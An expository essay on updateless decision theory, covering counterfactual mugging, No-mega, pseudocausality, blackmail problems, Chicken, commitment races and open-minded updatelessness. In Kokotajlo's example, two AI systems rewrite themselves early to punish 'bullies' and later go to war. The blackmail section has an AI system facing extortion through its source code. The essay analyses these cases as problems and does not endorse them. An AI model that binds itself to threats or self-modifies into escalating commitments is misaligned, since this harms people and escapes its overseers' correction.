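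Other commenters raised the stakes until Omega was asking for fifteen murders. One objected that anyone who seemed to receive this request was more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. The reply was to imagine a world where Omega is well known and has a long record of keeping its word. This removes doubts about fraud and madness, which one commenter thought were a large part of why refusing seems natural. But that world could still contain No-mega, who rewards people for refusing a *genuine* Omega.

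### Which prior counts?

Two commenters disagreed about whether No-mega still matters once Omega has appeared. One argued that it doesn't, because the chance of Omega existing is then about 1, while the chance of No-mega existing is still almost nil. The other objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update. If it uses the prior it had before meeting anyone, No-mega still counts. If it uses everything it now knows, then it also knows that the coin has landed tails, and paying just loses money.

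One attempted answer was that "I see Omega" is much more probable than "I see Omega, and No-mega is also watching". This deals with a No-mega who is present while Omega makes its request. But Caspian's No-mega appears *instead of* Omega, and an agent that never updates its prior can't give that No-mega less weight after seeing Omega.

A later LessWrong post, *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, turns the objection into a dilemma. Omega can convince the agent of its honesty only after they meet. If the agent updates on that meeting, it needs a reason not to update on the coin as well. If it doesn't update, all that matters is which policy was best under its original prior.

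To see how much this matters, suppose that before hearing of either predictor the agent gave each a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

| What the prior already includes | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the offer nor the coin | $0.00495 | $0.01 | refuse |
| Omega's offer, but not the coin | $4,950 | $0 | pay |
| Omega's offer and the coin | −$100 | $0 | refuse |

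Discussions of counterfactual mugging nearly always use the second of these priors. But in Nesov's version the agent never has that prior, because Omega announces the game and the result of the toss together. To construct it, we have to remove the result from what the agent knows while keeping the offer. Wei Dai's original theory treats all memories and sensory data as input, so it seems to require the first prior instead.

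One reply in the same thread is that a real agent would have a very broad prior, and would pay because people who make Omega's offer are more likely to exist than people who reward refusing it. The reply mentions the universal prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, roughly halving the weight for each extra bit. No-mega's description has to include both Omega's offer and No-mega's response to it, so it should be longer than Omega's. If it is just two bits longer, No-mega is a quarter as likely as Omega, and the agent should pay.

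But if No-mega offered $1 million, it would have to be less than 1/202 as likely as Omega for paying to remain the better policy, so its description would have to be about eight bits longer. A description can name a far larger prize with only a few more symbols, and the same is true for predictors that reward paying. Whether to pay then depends on a balance between possible predictors that nobody knows how to calculate. The post makes a similar complaint, that the chances of meeting a mugger and an anti-mugger aren't the only relevant quantities and that we don't know nearly enough to say which policy a given prior would favour.

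Another participant thinks this takes the example too literally. He argues that thought experiments are designed to examine particular features of a decision theory, and that Omega is assumed to be trustworthy in order to keep other situations out of the calculation. If the prior probability of anti-muggers affected the answer, he would change the thought experiment. His argument is a good reason to use the second prior when comparing theories, because that prior isolates the effect of updating on the coin. But the argument doesn't help an agent that has received an actual offer and is deciding whether to pay.

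The discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raises the more general worry that an updateless agent with a broad prior may end up obeying "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". A reader replies that any Bayesian agent can have this problem. For instance, it might refuse to eat apples because it thinks a God who never otherwise intervenes will reward it for this after death.

The reader is right that a bad prior can mislead an updateful agent too, especially about a God whose existence no evidence could disprove. But an updateful agent can at least ignore the Gods its evidence *has* ruled out. An updateless agent can't, if those Gods would have rewarded or punished it for what it is about to do. It needs a reasonable prior for worlds it knows to be unreal as well as for those that might be real. (A prior that has no place for Omega at all raises a separate problem.)

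### Which problems are fair tests?

Perhaps No-mega isn't a legitimate test of a decision theory. The commenter who invented MetaOmega said that No-mega seemed like "Just Cheating", though he had no formal way to tell which decision problems were legitimate. To illustrate, he invented O-mega, who kills the family of anyone who isn't an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist", presumably someone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

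Yudkowsky and Soares call a decision problem fair if the payoff can depend on what an agent does or would do, but not on how it decides. Formally, two agents with the same policy π must get the same payoff U(*w*, π) in every state *w*.

O-mega fails this test, as does a predictor that fines everyone who follows FDT. Someone who had memorised all of FDT's answers without understanding them would behave exactly like a follower of the theory but escape the fine.

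No-mega passes the fairness test because it treats two agents the same if they would respond to Omega in the same way. It pays anyone who would refuse Omega, whatever their reason. It would pay a causal decision theorist, a miser, or an updateless agent that had read a high number on the box. One commenter suggested that the possibility of meeting No-mega was a reason not to precommit to paying Omega. Another pointed out that No-mega also withholds the prize from people who made no precommitment but would have decided to pay when asked.

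Kavka's toxin puzzle is less straightforward because the billionaire pays people for what they intend at midnight, and two people who would both leave the toxin alone the next day might have had different intentions. If we count only their actions, the problem is unfair. A commenter under Nesov's post called the puzzle "unnecessarily mental" for a similar reason. If the billionaire instead paid people he predicted would drink, the problem would be fair.

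Ruling out unfair problems doesn't show that one response to Omega is best. No-mega and MetaOmega are both fair, but they reward opposite responses to the same request, so no policy can earn both rewards. A predictor can also penalise a theory without naming it, by finding a case where the theory's followers act differently from other agents and paying everyone who would do something else. No-mega does roughly this to agents that would pay Omega.

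A stricter condition, under which the payoff in one problem can't depend on how the agent would respond in another, would make the verdict depend on where we draw the boundary between problems. It would exclude No-mega's first appearance, since No-mega pays for a response to somebody else's offer, but not the version with *p* written on the box, which makes both offers part of a single problem. Omega pays on heads for a response to a request that it makes only on tails, so the condition would exclude Omega too if we counted heads and tails as separate problems.

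The commenter who complained of cheating thought the choice of decision theory need not depend on which superintelligences we meet, because an updateless agent that knows about No-mega still wins. This defends updateless decision theory as a way of choosing policies, but the agent's response to Omega still depends on how likely it thought No-mega was.

### Pseudocausality

Infra-Bayesian theory classifies these problems differently. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the theory basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post setting out the mathematics, makes the narrower claim that the theory captures most of updateless decision theory.

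In ordinary Bayesian theory, each hypothesis gives a single probability distribution over what will happen under a given policy. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow a set of distributions. The agent scores each policy by its worst expected value over that set, as if an adversary called Murphy chose the distribution, and picks the policy with the highest score.

The theory represents a predictor as a list of environments, one for each policy the predictor might have foreseen. If the agent ever contradicts the prediction, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary outcome with infinite reward. Murphy picks the environment that gives the agent the least, so he avoids any in which the agent has a chance of reaching Nirvana.

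| Agent's policy | Omega foresaw payment | Omega foresaw refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | infinite | $4,950 |
| Refuse | infinite | $0 | $0 |

The agent therefore pays. The method works because the coin lands tails half the time whatever Omega has predicted, so if the prediction is wrong, there is always some chance that Omega will ask for the money and the agent's response will reveal the error.

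*Pseudocausality* formalizes this feature. Let Θ(π) be the set of probability distributions that a hypothesis allows if the agent has policy π. Take any distribution *m* in Θ(π), and suppose another policy π′ agrees with π in every situation that has positive probability under *m*. The hypothesis is pseudocausal if *m* must then also belong to Θ(π′). In other words, the predictor can't treat two policies differently because of how the agent would respond in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

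Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes can break this condition. It is first necessary to say what the predictor is predicting, as *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* shows by listing four policies. An agent can always take one box, always take both, take one only if the large prize is there (a "conformist"), or take one only if it isn't (a "rebel"). In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the large prize is $100 and the other box contains $1. Omega supplies the $100 if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. We could also imagine an Omega that supplies it if the agent would take only that box on seeing it *empty*. With perfect prediction, the payoffs are:

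| Policy | Omega predicts the response to a full box | Omega predicts the response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | $100 | $100 |
| Always take both | $1 | $1 |
| Conformist | $100 | $1 |
| Rebel | $0 | $101 |

If Omega wrongly expects a conformist in the full-box version to always take both boxes, Omega leaves the large box empty. The conformist then takes both, as it always does when the large box is empty, and gets $1. It never sees the full box that would let it prove Omega wrong, so it never reaches Nirvana. Its worst case is $1, the same as for an agent that always takes both, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the conformist's policy. An updateless agent that trusted the prediction would value the conformist's policy $99 more than always taking both.

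Adding a little noise fixes this. Suppose Omega makes a mistake with probability ε, and so sometimes fills the box when it meant to leave it empty. The conformist then has some chance of exposing a false prediction, so the worst Murphy can do is let Omega predict correctly. The conformist scores 100(1 − ε) + ε dollars, against 1 + 100ε for always taking both. If ε is 1 per cent, the scores are $99.01 and $2. The noisy version is pseudocausal, and so is counterfactual mugging. MacAskill's Bomb is also pseudocausal if the simulated agent sees a bomb, because his predictor occasionally errs.

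Both versions in the table fall outside the class when the predictor is perfect, but the theory gives the wrong answer only in the full-box version. In the empty-box version, an agent can expose any false prediction that would cost it the large prize, because it will see that the box is empty and take only that box. The errors it can't expose are in its favour, so Murphy wouldn't choose them, and the theory correctly recommends being a rebel. Pseudocausality is thus sufficient for the Nirvana method to represent a problem faithfully, but not necessary for getting the right answer.

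*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that adding Nirvana always converts a pseudocausal hypothesis into an ordinary set of environments, and that removing Nirvana converts it back. It also proves that a best policy exists and that the agent is dynamically consistent, which it achieves by keeping track, when it updates, of what it would have received on observations it did not make. The paper also defines what it means to learn a class of hypotheses. If the agent can learn a class, and one of the hypotheses in it is true of the environment, then with enough patience the agent will do at least as well as that hypothesis allows it to guarantee.

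The results about best policies and consistency also cover perfect predictors if the agent works directly with the sets Θ(π). Turning problems with perfect predictors into sets of environments requires treating some impossible observations as having an infinitesimal probability. All the results also require that the agent's behaviour in the very distant future has little influence on the present. They allow an Omega that checks whether the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that checks whether it will do so forever.

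A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* wondered what the theory adds, since its treatment of Newcomb's problem looks like an EDT agent that gives no credence to worlds where Omega is wrong. That description is reasonable for Newcomb's problem, but in counterfactual mugging, an EDT agent that has seen tails refuses to pay even if it is certain that Omega is never wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because it compares whole policies from the start and still counts the heads branch after seeing tails. The theory therefore builds in the updateless answer and gives no independent reason to accept it. Its contribution is to show that an agent that reasons this way can also learn, at least within a certain class of problems.

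We have some reason to treat pseudocausality as a further condition of fairness, because an agent that sees something a hypothesis rules out ought to reject that hypothesis. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent that always takes both boxes should never see the large box full. If it did, the updateless answer would require it to keep acting as though the predictor were perfect, despite evidence that it isn't.

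Requiring pseudocausality doesn't rule out No-mega, however. As long as *p* is less than 1, Omega might come out of the box and ask for money, which might expose a false prediction about the agent's response. The problem is therefore pseudocausal, and paying still stops being the better policy at the same value of *p*, about 0.331. If *p* is exactly 1, Omega never asks, so No-mega's prediction can never be tested and the problem is not pseudocausal.

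The condition also wouldn't satisfy a critic who rejects the updateless answer even when the predictor makes mistakes. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, FDT recommends taking only one box, which Schwarz calls insane. An agent that sees money in both boxes and takes only one leaves money behind, whether or not the predictor had a small chance of being wrong.

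## Can opponents profit from an agent that commits early?

Omega and No-mega respond to an agent's policy but have nothing to gain. A blackmailer stands to gain, and so does a rival driver who wants the agent to get out of the way. Opponents like these try to predict what the agent would do and act on that prediction, so a commitment can deter them. It can also lead to disaster if they have made commitments of their own.

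### Two kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem called *counterfactual blackmail*. A researcher gets the source code of an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market, so she can predict its behaviour perfectly. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the system at least $150 million each. The virus would lie dormant for a day after its release, and the system could stop it only by paying her $100 million within that day. She is very risk-averse, so she will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.

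Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT agents compare losing $100 million with losing at least $150 million, and pay. An updateless agent compares policies as it would have before the virus appeared.

| Agent's policy if the virus appears | What the researcher does | Agent's result | Researcher's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | releases it | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| Refuse | keeps it to herself | $0 | $0 |

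Refusing removes her motive, because releasing the virus against an agent that refuses would cost her $150 million and earn her nothing. The refusal doesn't have to be certain. If the agent would pay with probability *r*, releasing the virus is worth 100*r* − 150(1 − *r*) million dollars to her on average, which is positive only if *r* is above 0.6. A researcher who dislikes risk would want a higher *r*. Unlike an agent that pays Omega, which loses $100 half the time, an agent that refuses a perfect predictor's blackmail never loses money because of its policy.

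An opponent can also profit by choosing what the agent learns. In *evidential blackmail*, from the same paper, the agent believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming and predicts whether the agent would pay if she sent it a message asking for $100 million. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message also explains this arrangement.

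An EDT agent that receives the message pays, since paying is evidence that there is no scandal and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But the payment does not prevent a scandal. An agent disposed to pay will get the message whenever there is no scandal, so it pays an average of $99.6 million (0.996 × $100 million). CDT and updateless agents both refuse, though the CDT agent still gives in to the virus.

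Refusing to pay for the virus works because the researcher releases it only if she expects to be paid. Suppose she would release it with probability *q* whatever she predicted. A policy of refusing then costs 150*q* million dollars on average and one of paying costs 100 million, so refusing is better only if *q* is below 2/3.

Commenters on LessWrong debated this question using the example of a baron who threatens to reveal a countess's secret unless she pays him. One argued that whoever precommits first wins. If the baron has already bound himself to carry out the threat, a countess who then resolves to ignore threats only ensures that he reveals her secret. Another replied that the countess can act as she would have wanted to precommit to act. A baron who could read her source code would then see that binding himself was pointless. But the baron can reason the same way. If he is disposed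 to carry out his threat whatever he reads in her code, her disposition to refuse won't protect her.

### What moving first is worth

Game theorists study commitment using *leadership games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best reply. Von Stengel and Zamir show in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, as a set, are at least as high as its equilibrium payoffs when both players move at once.

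*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which committing raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5. The payoffs below produce the same figures, with the leader's payoff listed first in each pair.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. If they move simultaneously, the leader plays top, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing top with probability *t*, the follower expects *t* from left and 1 − *t* from right, so it plays right when *t* is below 1/2. The leader then gets 5*t* + 2(1 − *t*) on average, which approaches 3.5 as *t* approaches 1/2. The leader therefore gains by committing to play bottom about half the time, even though it would never choose bottom without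 the commitment.

The follower has to be able to observe this commitment. If it can't, it will expect the leader to play top and will reply with left. The researcher in counterfactual blackmail can observe the agent's policy because she has its source code.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) agrees that the ability to commit generally makes an agent more powerful if the agent uses it carefully, though other people may suffer as a result. For example, a hacker who can credibly promise to restore a victim's files will collect more ransoms. But if an agent commits to cooperating no matter what others do, they can adapt their strategies to take advantage of it.

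According to von Stengel, the power to commit never hurts the player who has it. But he also discusses a simple economic model where the order of play is hard to settle because both players want to move first or both want to move second. The first case is more dangerous, since each player may commit before finding out what the other has done.

### Chicken against a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). Suppose a driver gets 0 for daring while the other swerves, −1 for swerving and −10 for a crash. The agent's opponent is a predictor who moves first, after perfectly predicting how the agent would respond to each move. The predictor has the same payoffs and chooses the move that gives him the highest payoff.

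An agent that swerves when it sees its opponent dare gives the opponent a reason to dare, and so gets −1. If the opponent knows that the agent will dare no matter what, he swerves to avoid a crash, and the agent gets 0, its best possible result.

However, some predictors might dare no matter what they predict, perhaps because they are reckless or have already committed to daring. Let *p* be the agent's prior probability of meeting such a predictor.

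| Agent's policy | Against the ordinary predictor | Against one who always dares | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Do the opposite of the predictor | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Do the same as the predictor | −1 | −10 | −1 − 9*p* |
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Always daring is therefore best while −10*p* is greater than −1, that is, while *p* is below 1/10. In general, the agent should refuse to give in only if the chance of an opponent who can't be deterred is less than the loss from giving in divided by the loss from the disaster. This threshold is 1/10 in Chicken and 100/150, or 2/3, in counterfactual blackmail. It makes sense to give in more readily in Chicken because the loss from swerving is small compared with the loss from crashing.

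If an agent committed to daring sees the predictor dare, it knows that this predictor always dares, because the ordinary predictor would have swerved. An updateless agent whose *p* was below 1/10 dares anyway, even though it can be certain that they will crash. Like MacAskill's agent in front of the bomb, it could still save itself by accepting a small loss.

### When both sides commit

Suppose that two agents are about to play Chicken and neither can see what the other has committed to. Each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will dare no matter what, and a 95 per cent chance that it will swerve if its opponent has committed to dare. Each calculates that committing to dare has an expected payoff of −0.5, compared with −1 for swerving, so both commit and they crash.

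Both agents applied the rule correctly, but their prior assigned far too low a probability to an opponent who reasoned as they did committing. If agents arrived one at a time and could see how many others had committed, they would stop committing once a tenth of the population had done so. When agents commit without looking, nothing keeps the number who commit to that level.

An agent that knew it was facing an exact copy of itself could avoid the crash. Both would make the same choice, so they would get −10 each if they dared and −1 each if they swerved. If the copies were numbered, UDT 1.1 could do better by having one dare and the other swerve, for an average of −0.5. But most opponents are not exact copies, and two agents can follow the same decision theory without their choices being so closely linked.

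Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents may feel pressure to commit as early as possible, before they understand what they are committing to. He considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it thinks will give in, and give in to anyone it thinks will carry out a threat. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

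Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order of learning rather than clock time, so an agent commits second if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own. An agent might work out, just by thinking about its opponent, that the opponent will dare no matter what. It will then want to swerve, like a driver who has watched the other throw a steering wheel out of the window. An opponent who foresees this has a reason to commit to daring, so the agent may lose its advantage by thinking about its opponent. To avoid this, it has to commit before it has thought very much.

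Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might make such a foolish commitment, because each has an incentive to commit before the others do, though all would be better off if everyone learned more first. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different mathematical rule for dividing the gains from a bargain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything then.

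### Refusing in proportion

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, originally proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of influence by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposal can stop the conflict from escalating if the two sides' commitments overlap a little. In Chicken, at least, the proposal can't be the whole answer, because two agents that both commit without simulating each other may still crash.

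Yudkowsky proposes a different remedy in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He thinks commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose he and another person can share $10 if they agree on a split but otherwise get nothing, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other person insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and so would have done better to ask for $5.

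This policy costs Yudkowsky money when he faces such a demand, because he gets about $3.33 on average instead of the $4 he would get by giving in. It gives people a reason not to make the demand, but only if they take his policy into account. Someone who always demands $6 gets just under $5 on average from people like him and $6 from people who give in. If enough people give in, that person can come out ahead overall, and might commit to the demand for this reason. Another commenter similarly argued that an exploiter may have committed early to gain bargaining power and won't necessarily respond to anyone else's policy.

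Wei Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution even in theory. He didn't see how to turn the reasoning about the $10 into a general decision theory, and said he had made little progress on the problem since 2009. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had described properties he thought a solution should have, but not how to derive one.

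### Acting on what one learns

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto describes a trade-off between responding well to new information and preventing opponents from exploiting the response. In Chicken, for example, an agent that swerves when the predictor dares avoids crashes, but the ordinary predictor dares because it expects the agent to swerve. Soto rejects the suggestion that an agent should learn everything and then decide which facts to use. That decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so an opponent could still exploit the agent.

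Suppose an agent in Chicken starts with an estimate of 5 per cent for *p* and looks for evidence about the predictor's character. An ordinary predictor who knows this can act recklessly until the estimate rises above 10 per cent and the agent decides to swerve. But if the agent ignores all evidence of recklessness, it will crash into predictors who really are reckless. It therefore needs to decide in advance which evidence to act on, which depends on how common it thinks pretence is.

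Acting on information doesn't always weaken an agent, though. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a game in which one player moves and a second sees the move before replying. The second player can steer the first by replying as aggressively as possible to every move except the one it wants, if the first can foresee the replies. The agent in Chicken is vulnerable because it makes whatever reply is best for it at the time, not because it takes its opponent's move into account.

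Yudkowsky objects to Soto that an updateless agent need not stay ignorant unless somebody punishes it for knowing. This is correct for an agent that has already settled on a policy. If the agent will dare no matter what it sees, it can study the predictor as closely as it likes without giving the predictor any power over it.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) describes a game in which Bob can choose a joint project with Alice, choose a guessing game rigged in his favour, or decline to play. If Alice can simulate him for free, he would get −150 from the guessing game, and she could also use the simulation to betray him in the joint project, so he declines to play. If simulating him costs her 101, it is worth doing to protect herself in the guessing game, but not to betray him in the project. She must decide whether to simulate him before she knows which game he has chosen,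 so she has to do it some of the time to keep him away from the guessing game. Free simulation hurts Alice only because Bob expects her to misuse it, so if she had a known policy of never betraying him, she could accept it and still have the joint project.

Soto replied that he was only caricaturing updateless agents when he described them as scared of information. His concern is that no rule for choosing which information to act on works for every belief an agent might have. For example, two agents playing Chicken can have the same payoffs and follow the same theory but differ in *p*. The agent with a *p* of 5 per cent expects −0.5 from always daring, so it should ignore what the predictor does. The agent with a *p* of 20 per cent expects −2 from always daring and −1 from giving way, so it should respond to what the predictor does.

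Soto therefore thinks that updateless agents with different priors may fail to coordinate, and he knows of no convincing argument that superintelligent agents would converge on priors that let them coordinate. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve this automatically. A more intelligent agent finds it easier to beat a human at Go but not a copy of itself, because the copy has improved by the same amount. Likewise, more intelligent bargainers can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to cheat one another.

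Yudkowsky's objection does not solve this problem. It shows that information is harmless to an agent with a suitable policy, but an agent may have to learn about its opponents to find out which policy is suitable. The problem is worse if the agent has overlooked some kinds of opponent, or if its own calculations can reveal what an opponent has committed to.

### Two more tests

These cases call for two separate tests of any proposed rule:

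- **Performance against a best-responder.** The agent should do well against an opponent who knows its policy and makes the best reply to it.
- **Performance against its own rule.** The agent should do well against another agent that follows the same rule, even if the two have different priors.

In Chicken, an agent that always dares gets the best possible result against a driver who best-responds to it, but crashes if the other driver follows the same rule. A commenter on Soto's post suggested a compromise in which the agent tries to agree on a shared coin toss to decide who dares and who swerves. If the other driver insists on always daring, the agent also dares some of the time, often enough that the other driver does worse by insisting.

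With the payoffs used here, a driver who accepts a fair coin gets −0.5 on average. A driver who always dares gets −10*r* if the agent dares with probability *r*, so *r* needs to be slightly above 1/20 to make accepting the coin the better choice. Against a driver who can't be deterred, the agent then gets about −1.45, compared with −1 for simply swerving. The table assumes that each driver can find out the other's policy before the coin toss.

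| Rule | Against a best-responder | Against the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 |
| Propose a fair coin, and sometimes dare if the other refuses | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Soto replied to the commenter that the other player might punish any idea of fairness that was too far from its own. Suppose each driver insists on a coin weighted 60 to 40 in its own favour and refuses the other's coin. A driver who accepts the other's coin gets −0.6 on average, so each must dare slightly more than 6 per cent of the time to deter the other from refusing. If both do this, they get about −0.98 each, close to what they would get by swerving. But if each punishes the other's refusal by daring half the time, they crash in one game out of four and average −3 each.

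## What if the agent discovers a possibility it had not considered?

*Awareness growth* occurs when an agent conceives of a possibility for the first time. For example, an agent playing Chicken may never have imagined an opponent that cannot be deterred. Unlike an agent that puts the chance of such an opponent at 5 per cent, perhaps wrongly, it has no estimate at all. Awareness growth is a problem for any rule that requires an agent to follow the policy that was best by its prior.

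### Why this is not ordinary updating

Someone who learns A and updates by conditionalization changes their probability for B to P(A & B)/P(A). This works only if their prior already covers both A and B. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) distinguish learning from evidence, which shrinks an agent's universe by ruling out states, from awareness growth, which expands it. In one of their examples, Columbus could plan for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not for finding a continent he had no idea existed.

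Before an agent discovers a possibility, she doesn't assign it a probability of zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that an agent who gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen and would bet her entire wealth against it. An unaware agent wouldn't make that bet, because she has no opinion about whether the event will happen.

The updateless formula adds up P(*w*) × U(*w*, π) over all states, but a newly discovered state has no P(*w*). The agent can leave the state out and keep its policy, or it can write a new prior that includes the state. There are many such priors, so "best by the prior" no longer determines a single policy.

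An agent can discover a new possibility without getting any new evidence. Suppose an agent that intends to pay Omega reads about No-mega, the predictor that rewards people who would refuse. Reading about No-mega doesn't make it more likely to exist, but if the agent decides it should have assigned No-mega more than 0.495 times Omega's probability, refusing becomes the better policy.

### Open-minded and closed-minded agents

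In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe two ways an updateless agent can respond to a discovery. They worry that early AI systems in a commitment race will bind themselves before thinking of everything relevant, such as a rival's unfamiliar idea of fairness.

A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps its first policy. This makes it dynamically consistent, but its policy may come from a prior with a serious gap. Sometimes it can't follow the policy, like a board-game player who discovers halfway through that the rules forbid the move she had planned.

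As Macé and colleagues use the term, an *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had when it first chose its policy, given everything it can now conceive of. It then switches to the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. It still doesn't conditionalize on anything it has observed since that first choice.

Suppose a man has never imagined anything like Omega until it tells him that the coin landed tails. If he is closed-minded, he uses his old prior, which doesn't include the $10,000 prize and so gives him no reason to pay the $100. If he is open-minded, he asks what probability *q* he should have given Omega's offer before he heard it. The coin is still fair in this new prior, so a policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950*q* dollars. He pays however small *q* is, unless he also thinks of something like No-mega.

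### How Alice comes to swerve

Macé and colleagues use the game of Chicken as an example. A driver gets 0 for daring while the other swerves, −1 for giving way and −10 for a crash. Alice moves second, against a predictor who has foreseen how she will respond. At first she can conceive only of an ordinary predictor, who makes the best reply to her policy. She plans to dare whatever he does, and is certain that this will make him swerve.

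Then she sees him dare. This should have been impossible, so she considers for the first time a predictor who dares no matter what. (She could also have doubted her senses, but the example does not cover that.) A sane predictor might do this because he predicted her policy wrongly, or because he made a commitment of his own for reasons she had never considered.

To describe Alice's position, we now have to record what she can conceive of as well as what she has seen. This gives her three possible histories:

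| History | What Alice sees | Predictors she can conceive of |
|---|---|---|
| First | a swerve | ordinary only |
| Second | a dare | ordinary only |
| Third | a dare | ordinary, and one who always dares |

The second history exists only in Alice's original picture of the game, because in fact any dare gives her the new idea. She originally planned to dare in the first two histories. She still has to decide whether to keep daring or swerve in the third.

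An ordinary predictor foresees what she would do if she had the new idea. If she would keep daring, he swerves, and she gets 0 without ever having the idea. If she would swerve, he dares, knowing that this will give her the idea, which will make her swerve, and she gets −1.

Let *p* be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned to a predictor who always dares. As in the earlier game, daring is worth −10*p* and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

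If Alice treats the two types as equally likely, *p* is 1/2 and she swerves, because −1 is better than −5. She learns nothing from the dare about which type she faces, since both types dare against someone who will give way. Macé and colleagues call this way of setting the prior unrealistic and suggest that she might instead consider the evolutionary processes that shape how her opponents reason. If that led her to a *p* of 5 per cent, she would keep daring, as a closed-minded agent would.

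### Ex ante optimal or unexploitable?

When *p* is above 1/10, an ordinary predictor profits by giving Alice an idea. Macé and colleagues define an agent as exploitable through awareness growth if, for some priors and some type of adversary, two conditions hold:

1. The adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness.
2. Against that adversary, the policies that are best by the agent's new prior earn strictly less than the policies that were best before the discovery, with both evaluated from the agent's new standpoint.

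Alice meets both conditions. The ordinary predictor's best policy is to dare, and his daring makes her aware of the other type. Against him, her new policy earns −1, whereas her old one would have earned 0.

Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions of open-minded updatelessness. The *ex ante optimal* version always adopts the policy that is best by the revised prior. The *unexploitable* version does the same unless that would make the agent exploitable, in which case it accepts only policies that were acceptable before the discovery. Unlike closed-mindedness, this version still lets an agent learn from discoveries that no adversary can use against her, such as a road missing from her map.

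| *p* | Expected payoff from daring | Expected payoff from swerving | Ex ante optimal version | Unexploitable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | dare | dare |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | swerve | dare |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | swerve | dare |

In the last two rows, swerving is the only policy that is optimal by the revised prior and daring is the only one that is unexploitable, so no rule can guarantee both properties in every problem. The conflict arises when an adversary can cause a discovery and gains from the agent's resulting change of policy. The change must also hurt the agent in the worlds where the adversary causes the discovery, but be best across all the worlds in the revised prior.

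Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version because they think the other version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. The last row supports their view, since Alice denies the ordinary predictor his gain by refusing to give way, but her expected payoff is −5 when it could have been −1.

Oddly, the definition of exploitability also makes Alice's choice depend on how she learned about predictors who always dare. Suppose a friend had told her about them the day before, and she had given them a probability of 50 per cent. She would plan to swerve, an ordinary predictor would dare, and she would lose the same 1 point. But she wouldn't count as exploitable, because she would learn nothing new from his dare. Under the unexploitable version, Alice therefore swerves if she got the idea from a friend and dares if she got it from the predictor, although she faces the same opponents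 with the same probabilities.

### Threats aimed at open-minded agents

Kokotajlo, who described the commitment races problem, objected that open-mindedness doesn't solve it. A threatener who recognises an open-minded agent can make a threat the agent has never imagined. The agent won't update on the threat, but its awareness will grow and it will give in anyway. Agents would then race to commit to outlandish strategies, hoping others would add those strategies to their priors and adapt to them. He asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, in which someone learns that you give in to threats and so threatens you.

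The reply to Kokotajlo was that opponents have an incentive to make an open-minded agent aware only of things it would have wanted to be aware of from the start. If Alice had known about both types all along, she would have wanted to swerve when *p* is high, and ordinary predictors would have taken advantage of her in that case too. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that a reconstructed prior is harder to influence than beliefs that respond to evidence, since an opponent can't change the prior by doing something it already covers. He still wanted to know how much of the problem this removes.

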